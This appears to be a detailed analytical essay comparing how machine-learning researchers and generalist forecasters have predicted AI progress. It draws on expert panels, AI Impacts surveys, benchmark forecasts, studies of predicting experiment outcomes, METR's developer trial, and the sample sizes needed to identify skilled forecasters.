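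The groups remained far apart on the consequences. The experts gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took rapid acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change the world, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

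With only eight experts, one person's change of mind can noticeably shift the median. METR treats the results as only suggestive. But they fit the pattern of the larger tournament, in which the two groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do in the near future than about how much harm it would cause. If that pattern is general, adding machine-learning researchers to a panel should help most with questions about capabilities, where better evidence could also bring the two groups together.

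### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its current panel more questions that can be settled soon. Since the summer of 2025, it has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, with members of the public for comparison. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The panel's headline figures usually combine all the professions into one "expert" median, so an economist's forecast of results on a programming test counts as much as a computer scientist's.

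The two groups have mostly agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the survey of November and December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, a difference that could be due to chance. When the groups disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress, as they had in 2022.

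The panel's experts still underestimated AI progress on at least one benchmark. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming problems, and the panel forecast the best score any AI system would get on its hardest set. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' 2030 figure almost five years early.

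The miss was smaller than it sounds, because that set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. A model that solved all three would have scored 20%, already more than the median expert predicted for 2026. Anyone who looked at the results problem by problem could have noticed this, even without a background in machine learning.

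Luck can also raise the record score on such a short test. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 16% of the time. Since the question was about the best score by any model, developers had many chances to get lucky. A good forecaster should therefore have predicted a record higher than the ability of the typical leading model. Some superforecasters did expect much more progress than the median expert, and the most optimistic quarter of them predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

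By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had moved closer to the experts' view of AI's long-term importance. The Institute had asked the panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, nine months apart:

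| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap shrank by more than half in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts by twice as much as the experts did. This is some evidence that the experts had been closer to the truth in 2025, since the superforecasters came to think their own earlier forecasts were too low. But both groups read the same news, the superforecasters may have moved too far, and nobody can score either forecast before 2040.

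The two groups gave almost the same forecast for AGI, and the superforecasters had even come to expect it slightly earlier than the experts. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

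The same survey included a question about METR's time horizon that will resolve at the end of 2026, this time for the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left.

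The experts and superforecasters were nearly tied on that question, but the superforecasters, who are generalists, expected a system to reach eight hours sooner. Their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate a system would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median of 2030 therefore implies that progress will slow down sharply, although medians from many people needn't fit a single path.

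The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions like these to identify its most accurate panellists and see what they believe about other subjects. The most useful result for Arb's proposal would be separate scores for the computer scientists and the superforecasters on the same technical questions. A combined expert score could hide an advantage among the people who build AI systems, or make them seem more accurate than they are.

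## Surveys and public track records

Machine-learning researchers and generalists have mostly forecast AI separately. Researchers have answered large surveys, sponsors have paid generalists to predict benchmark scores, and a few people close to the technology have published detailed predictions under their own names. Some of these forecasts are older than any of the joint panels, and enough of them can now be checked against outcomes to show what kinds of mistakes people made.

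### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, with four rounds since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round. AI Impacts announced the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The December 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the new results.

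| When researchers answered | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to June 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 used) | 10% |

AI Impacts sends its survey to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain conferences and journals. It used two of these venues at first and has used six since 2023. The respondents therefore resemble Arb's "ML pros" much more than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament did, since many of those experts may never have trained a model. But most survey respondents are academics (82% in 2016). According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

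That gap probably shifts the surveys' forecasts toward slower progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth. Interviews with 25 people can't show how large the difference is, or which side is right.

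The people who reply also differ a little from those who don't. In 2016 the respondents had fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents (2,741 on average against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a researcher expected advanced AI. Forecasts varied much more with where researchers had studied. Respondents with first degrees from Asian universities expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and those from North American universities in 74. Both groups had papers accepted at the same conferences, so something other than technical competence must account for most of the 44-year gap.

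A more serious limit is that respondents put little effort into their answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the survey takes about 15 minutes. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament worked on their forecasts for months. The surveys therefore collect the first guesses of typical researchers, whereas Arb proposed finding the few researchers who like forecasting and are good at it.

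### The same question in different words

The surveys' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three date-probability pairs, and the survey team fits a smooth curve through them. The team then averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

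The year when the average forecast reaches 50% may not be one that any respondent would choose. Suppose one researcher gives the event a 50% chance by 2035 and near certainty by 2050, while another gives it 10% by 2050 and 50% by 2150. Their average is about 55% in 2050, so the published date would fall just before 2050, roughly 15 years after the first researcher's 50% date and a century before the second's.

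The wording of the question has a large effect too. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who would answer "17 years" when asked about 50% should answer "50%" when asked about 17 years. But in 2023 the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. The survey team assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups can't explain the gap.

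Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally to arrive at 2047. The difference between the versions could easily spoil a comparison with generalists. If one study asked researchers for years and another asked superforecasters for probabilities, the researchers could appear to expect AI in half the time even if the two groups agreed.

Asking about jobs produces an even larger gap. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people:

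| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the forecast dates for the two should be close together. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in the 2025 journal version of their 2023 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of difficulties. Some may also have forecast when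 employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

In the 2016 survey, respondents from North American universities predicted that AI would take 74 years to master every task but 124 years to take over the job of AI researcher. These forecasts seem inconsistent, though different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, the respondents were forecasting their own work, where their knowledge should have helped most.

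Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it, which took less imagination than forecasting directly. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. A funder who wants a single date therefore has some reason to prefer the one for tasks, though agreement between two guesses by the same profession is not strong support.

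Wording made much less difference to answers about extreme danger. In 2023 the median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5% or 10% in every version of the question. The median for the general version rose from 5% to 10% by the end of 2024. Consistent answers show that the respondents had something like a settled opinion, but nobody can check whether it is accurate.

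Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, describe the respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical influences on AI. They treat the effects of question wording as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy, and point out that when answers differ so widely, few can be close to the truth. But they still think researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they are familiar with the technology.

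### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can score the forecasts of human-level AI yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. Grace and colleagues pointed out at the time that these would later provide evidence of how reliable the experts were. Each milestone had at least 24 respondents. The outcomes of several are now fairly clear:

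| Milestone | 50% date, from the 2016 survey | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | Pluribus, an AI system, beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Start of 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
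| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Late 2024 | Not achieved by then |
| Write a history essay that would earn high marks at school | Start of 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a better score than theirs in 2025 |

If a group's 50% dates are well calibrated, about half of the events should come before their dates and half after, so a date isn't wrong just because the event comes earlier. The Putnam miss is still remarkably large. In November 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper of the contest, which is for university students. That was about 24 years ahead of the researchers' date. The best human score on the same paper was 90.

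The researchers' forecasts were too late for writing, programming and mathematics, and too early for robots that handle objects. This pattern bears on whether AI experts did better on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament because they were well informed or because they were optimistic about their own field, which the tournament left open. The researchers ranked the milestones badly, expecting robots to fold laundry 28 years before an AI system could match the best young mathematicians, whereas mere optimism would have led them to give early dates for everything. Their ranking was reasonable in 2016, since few people foresaw how much models would learn from text, but it means that they could not tell from their knowledge of the field which part of it would advance fastest.

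Six milestones are too few for a score, and I have left out many whose wording invites argument.

One survey question was when AI would run telephone banking as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans", and two fair judges could easily disagree about whether that had happened.

Researchers' later answers about the same milestones are hard to interpret. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across rounds, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, which suggests that progress had disappointed people. But the survey asks how many years from now a task will become feasible, and it keeps tasks that AI may already have mastered. A respondent in 2023 who thought that AI had mastered poker in 2019 could not give a date before 2023, so some dates would have moved later even if every milestone had arrived on time.

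### Moving dates for human-level AI

The date researchers expected for all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. Their expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024.

The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years. When 2025 passed without that happening, the 10% had to move to later years, which should have made the median date later too. The date moved earlier instead, so progress must have been considerably faster than researchers expected. Their later answers therefore imply that their 2016 and 2022 forecasts put the date too late. They may have overreacted since, and the 2024 answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

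Older predictions are a reason to be cautious about any forecast that puts human-level AI a couple of decades away. The news site BreezyScroll quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". In the best-known study of that record, from 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the year, and experts' dates followed much the same pattern as non-experts'.

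This suggests that people tend to answer "about 20 years" when they don't know. It doesn't prove that experts were no better than the public at predicting human-level AI, because it had not arrived and only predictions whose dates had passed could be marked wrong. The surveys' latest figures, 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024, are both close to 20 years, but the 2016 figure was 45, so researchers have not always given that answer.

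### Generalists on benchmarks

The best-known test of generalists on AI began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts from Hypermind, the company behind the disease-forecasting project. Its forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
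| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters began. They expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. They had predicted about 21% for June 2023, but the best system scored about 70%.

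Steinhardt's own expectations make this less damaging to generalists. He had helped create MATH and MMLU, so few people knew the tests better. Yet in 2021 he wrote that he was surprised by how high the forecasters' prediction for 2025 was. He is only one researcher, but deferring to him on this question would have made the forecast worse.

The jump came from Minerva, a model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Google also had it try each problem many times and give its most common answer. Someone on the Minerva team could easily have forecast the result in the spring of 2022. A researcher elsewhere might have known that both techniques were promising, but not that Google was about to combine them on such a large model. Steinhardt had no more of this private information than Hypermind's forecasters did.

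Generalists who had seen the jump still did not adjust enough. The 2022 tournament closed four months after Minerva appeared, yet its superforecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. But Hypermind's forecasters expected too much progress on the altered images, a problem that researchers had worked on for years with slow results.

### Well-known individuals and the selection problem

Some people close to the technology have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Another author, Eli Lifland, had done machine-learning research and ranked first all-time on a forecasting platform run by RAND, so he is close to the kind of person Arb had in mind.

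Early in 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, but on the measures the team could quantify, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best coding agents would fix 85% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best systems that August fixed about 75%.

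At 65% of the predicted speed, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months, so the events of late 2027 would arrive in the first half of 2029. That is a substantial error, but if something like those events happened in 2029, the scenario would have been far closer than the researchers' forecast of 2042. The team graded its own work. The grade also doesn't exactly measure the members' best forecasts, because their median dates were mostly later than the scenario's.

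Kokotajlo already had a reputation when he wrote *AI 2027*, largely because many readers had come to see his 2021 essay describing the following five years as impressively accurate. Such a reputation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people look up old predictions that came true and forget the rest. Suppose 200 people publish bold forecasts. Ten have real insight and are right half the time, while the other 190 are guessing and are right one time in ten. Five people with insight and 19 lucky guessers would be right, so only about a fifth of those who become known for their foresight would have real insight.

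A forecast that someone makes *after* becoming known is much more informative. If all 24 people in the example made another prediction of the same kind, two or three of the insightful ones and about two of the lucky ones would be right again, so more than half of the people with two successes would have insight. *AI 2027* is valuable because its readers knew who had made its predictions before they knew the results, so nobody could have chosen the authors for having been right about 2025.

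Contests that record every entry in advance reduce the problem further, because they also count the people who did badly. AI Digest, a project that Lifland co-founded, asked several hundred people at the start of 2025 to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI, and ran another survey for 2026. One year's winner may still be lucky, so doing well in both years would be much better evidence of skill, as repeated success was for the superforecasters.

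The same caution applies to executives. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders know things that others don't, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. In addition, people who expected slow progress were less likely to found or lead such a company.

### Why the records don't produce a ranking

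Both groups badly underestimated AI at mathematics, the researchers on the Putnam contest and the generalists on MATH, but their errors can't be compared directly. The researchers were forecasting decades ahead from 2016, before the first large language models existed. Hypermind's forecasters had an easier task because they were looking less than a year ahead from 2021. They also competed for prizes, while the researchers spent a few minutes on each question. The researchers predicted dates and the forecasters predicted scores, so there is no common measure of which error was worse. Only panels that ask both groups the same question on the same day avoid these problems.

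The records are more useful for correcting forecasts than for choosing forecasters, but a correction has to depend on the kind of task and on who made the forecast. Bringing every date forward by a third, on the grounds that people underestimate AI, would have improved the 2016 forecasts for essays, programming and the Putnam contest. It would have made those for laundry and LEGO worse, and *AI 2027* worse still.

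## Predicting the results of individual experiments

If understanding machine learning helps people forecast it, researchers should be able to predict which of two methods will work better. This task is much narrower than forecasting AI progress, but it is a convenient test because thousands of past experiments have known results and researchers make such judgements every week. Researchers have done badly in the few tests so far, though none included generalist forecasters.

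### Which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the main test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They used a language model to extract pairs of competing methods and their scores from AI conference papers. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety rules), compared on which succeeds more often. Both results came from the same paper, because results in different papers can differ for reasons unrelated to the methods, such as how researchers prepared their data. The winner was the method that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and 16 students checked the rest against the papers. The rate of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth. That left 1,585 pairs for testing.

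Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, to predict which method won in each of 45 pairs. Five experts covered each of five topics, including reasoning and AI agents. The experts had written an average of 19 papers each, and about two-thirds had published on their assigned topic. They read descriptions of both methods with the results left out, and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

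| Predictor | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of the five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' votes were no more accurate than a coin toss. The sample is small but large enough to rule out much skill. If each expert had been right 60% of the time, with independent errors, a vote of five would have been right 68% of the time, and the chance of getting only 22 pairs right would have been below 1%. Experts who were right 55% of the time would have done this badly about one time in ten, so these experts may have had a slight ability that the test missed.

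The 60% for the best experts is weak evidence of the talented minority that Arb's proposal depends on, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic by their scores on these same pairs. If five people toss coins to answer nine questions, the best of them will get 69% right on average. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. They sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

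### Checks for leaks and shortcuts

The AI system in the table is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 older pairs and gave a tool for searching the literature. It was right on 77% of the full test set, so the experts' 45 pairs were harder than usual. It beat the experts by only seven pairs, which could be luck.

To keep GPT-4.1 from answering from memory, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one method published after the model's training data ended in June 2024, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also excluded three answers from experts who had already read about both methods. As a further check, they tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished research. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but coin tosses would do at least as well 8% of the time.

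The trained system was about as accurate when the older method had won as when the newer one had. This suggests that it wasn't simply choosing the newer method, which would often be right because researchers mostly publish methods that beat older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods also had little effect on its choices. It did slightly favour longer descriptions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may use other shortcuts they didn't find.

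We learn more about researchers from the training results than from the contest. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training on past pairs and 77% after it. The same training improved the older GPT-3.5, whose knowledge of AI research stopped in 2021, only from 45% to 54%. Knowledge of the field and practice on scored examples both seem to have been necessary, although GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model. The experts had the knowledge but far fewer than 6,000 scored examples. If people learn this skill in a similar way, researchers who recorded and checked their predictions might do much better than those in this test.

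### Later tests

Later studies confirm that the outcomes of such experiments are partly predictable, which makes the experts' failure more telling. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model they had trained picked the better idea in 77.1% of its test pairs, while GPT-5, without special training, did so in 61.1%. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which made the task easier than many of the choices researchers face. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, compared complete solutions to machine-learning problems and reported 61.5% accuracy for language models that had also read an analysis of the data.

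Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether AI models could predict the size of a change's effect as well as its direction. AI models proposed changes to working programs for eight small problems, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Five models then saw the code for each of 269 changes and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects.

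One change in that study made the regularisation in the dog-breed classifier's initial settings ten times stronger. Regularisation penalises large internal weights so that the program doesn't fit its examples too closely. GPT-6 Astra had proposed the change as a plausible idea that would make the score worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large fall, and there were plausible technical reasons to expect one, but the score rose by about as much as a typical change moved it. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the surprises may be random variation.

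None of these three studies reports a human comparison group, so they don't replicate the finding about experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) offers some support for it. The study had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model, and compared reviewers' scores from before and after the work was done. The scores for the AI's ideas fell much further. Their effectiveness scores dropped from 6.00 to 4.13, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), while those for the experts' ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. A funder who relied on the first scores would have backed the AI's ideas and gained nothing by it, although the small final difference between the two groups could be chance.

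Wen and colleagues asked their experts to pick a winner, but not to give a probability. Probabilities matter because a forecaster who usually doesn't know the answer can still be useful if they can tell when they do. Nobody knows whether machine-learning researchers can tell, and evidence from other fields is mixed. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences correctly answered only about 20% of questions about experiments, but 80% of those they had rated most predictable and 5% of those they had rated least predictable. By contrast, in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people who test web pages for a living correctly predicted which version would win 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident.

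### METR's trial of AI tools

Researchers have also tried to forecast how much AI would help programmers. For METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code is public. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, chance decided whether the developer was allowed to use AI. Becker and colleagues asked the developers and two groups of outside experts how AI would change the time needed:

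| Who | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| 16 developers, forecast | −24% |
| The same developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Tasks took longer with AI, although everyone had expected it to save time. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI laboratories, were no more accurate than the economists. They knew the design of the trial and had a financial reason to be careful. Under the usual payment rule, a forecaster who predicted 38% less time would have earned about $20, while one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49.

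A good generalist might have made the same mistake. Two earlier experiments on assigned programming exercises had found speedups of 56% and 21%. Their average is 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts forecast. This may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who took a base rate from those studies would have done no better. The exercises were poor guides to work on large projects that the developers already knew extremely well. To adjust for that difference, a forecaster needed to understand software maintenance more than neural networks.

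The developers did have that understanding, and their forecasts were the least wrong, though still far off. Their knowledge helped them rank tasks by how much AI would help, but gave them the wrong idea of its overall effect. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings, and the slowdown was greatest where they had predicted the smallest. A funder could use such forecasts to choose where to introduce a tool first, but not to estimate how much time it would save.

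The measured result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, which barely excludes no effect. One of the developers wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, the trial understated how useful it was.

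This problem became much worse in METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR therefore believes the true savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

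METR (2026) then asked people directly, in a survey published in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered that developers in the first trial had thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't. If the high reports are even roughly right, the experts' forecast was badly wrong for early 2025 but may have been about right, or too low, a year later. Experts can thus foresee an effect but misjudge when it will arrive, which is a serious error for anyone using their forecasts to plan.

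### What researchers thought other researchers believed

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), tested whether researchers could predict the opinions of their own community. In May and June 2022, it asked 327 active NLP researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements, and what share of their colleagues would agree. Their largest error was on a statement about scaling, that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

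Someone who always guessed 50% would have missed by about 15 percentage points on average on the 17 statements about the state of the field, scaling, AGI and language understanding. Over the whole survey, slightly confident respondents missed by 18.5 points and completely confident ones by 20.9. The comparison is rough because the remaining statements may have been harder to guess. Still, years in the field don't seem to have given these researchers an accurate picture of it. Michael and colleagues suspect that public debate, much of it on Twitter, had made some views look more popular than they were.

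A researcher could be bad at predicting opinions but good at predicting what AI will do. Still, the survey suggests that a few researchers' accounts of what "the field" expects may be wrong. It also recorded some forecasts of events. For example, 61% of the researchers thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw on specific results from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science, and 30% expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half within ten years.

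### From single results to overall progress

A forecaster can predict a field's progress well without knowing which ideas will work. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ideas a year and each has a 10% chance of working. Someone who knows only this rate will expect 10 successes, and the actual number will be between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. Knowing which ideas will work would save the laboratory a lot of money but make the forecast of its yearly progress only a little more precise.

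Errors cancel out in a trend or an average of forecasts only if they are independent, because any bias they share remains. In METR's trial, the 54 machine-learning experts' average forecast of how AI tools would change the time developers took was 57 percentage points too low, because nearly everyone had overestimated the tools. Shared beliefs like this therefore matter more to forecasts of AI progress than picking the best forecasters. In the only trial that both machine-learning experts and economists forecast, the two groups were equally wrong.

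The contest between pairs of ideas also leaves out much of what researchers know. Every method in it had been good enough for somebody to publish or use as a comparison, so the contest doesn't measure how well researchers reject hopeless ideas, which they may be very good at. Some researchers may also have judged a method correctly and still been marked wrong, because authors often tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

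Nine minutes is also very little time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts much better conditions. Each expert spent four to 16 paid hours reading about the subject, then designed a series of experiments using up to 40 hours on a powerful chip, while an AI system wrote the code. The experts could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, as they do at work. The standard was the best expert attempt on each of eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 matched it with less than half the computing time. The study didn't include generalists, so it can't show how much the experts' understanding contributed. It measures how well people search for a good method, which depends partly on foresight and partly on correcting mistakes quickly.

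These results are a serious problem for one version of Arb's argument, that someone who understands how a method works can foresee whether it will succeed. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that researchers know useful facts, such as which tests contain errors or what a laboratory is about to scale up, because neither the pairs nor the trial gave researchers much chance to use such facts. The results do not favour generalists either, because a generalist who knew nothing about machine learning would get about half of the pairs right by guessing, the same as the experts' vote.

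## Finding the good forecasters among researchers

Arb's proposal depends on identifying good forecasters by their performance. Leech and Yagudin covered this in half a sentence, but it may be the hardest part of the plan to carry out. AI questions resolve slowly and their outcomes tend to be correlated, so a funder can learn much less from a researcher's record than one would expect from the number of questions.

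### How many questions it takes

Suppose Ines and Tom forecast whether AI systems will reach a series of targets. Ines gives every target a 60% chance and Tom gives each 40%. When a system reaches a target, Ines's Brier score is 0.16 and Tom's is 0.36. When none does, the scores are reversed. If systems reach 55% of the targets in the long run, Ines will average 0.25 and Tom 0.27. Her lead of 0.02 is about 7%, more than twice the lead that experienced forecasters had over health professionals in the disease project.

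Each question moves the comparison by 0.2 in one direction or the other, so the standard deviation of the differences is also about 0.2. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√n. By convention, people attribute a gap to more than luck only if it is at least two standard errors wide. Setting 2 × 0.2/√n equal to a gap of 0.02 gives n = 400 questions.

Even with 400 questions, an organiser would detect Ines's lead only about half the time, because luck shrinks the measured gap as often as it widens it. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 800 questions. Larger gaps take far fewer. A participant in the Good Judgment Project says in *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post on the newsletter Telling the Future, that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Under the assumptions above, 100 questions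 would reveal a gap of 0.04.

All this assumes that the questions are independent, and AI questions aren't, as the benchmark results in the 2022 tournament showed. If every pair of score differences has a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.05, which sounds negligible, this is what happens to the comparison:

| Questions asked | Worth this many independent ones | Smallest visible gap, if independent | Smallest visible gap, if r = 0.05 |
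| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 0.089 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| 400 | 19 | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.090 |

The third column can keep shrinking, but the last can't, because no number of questions is ever worth more than 1/r, or 20.

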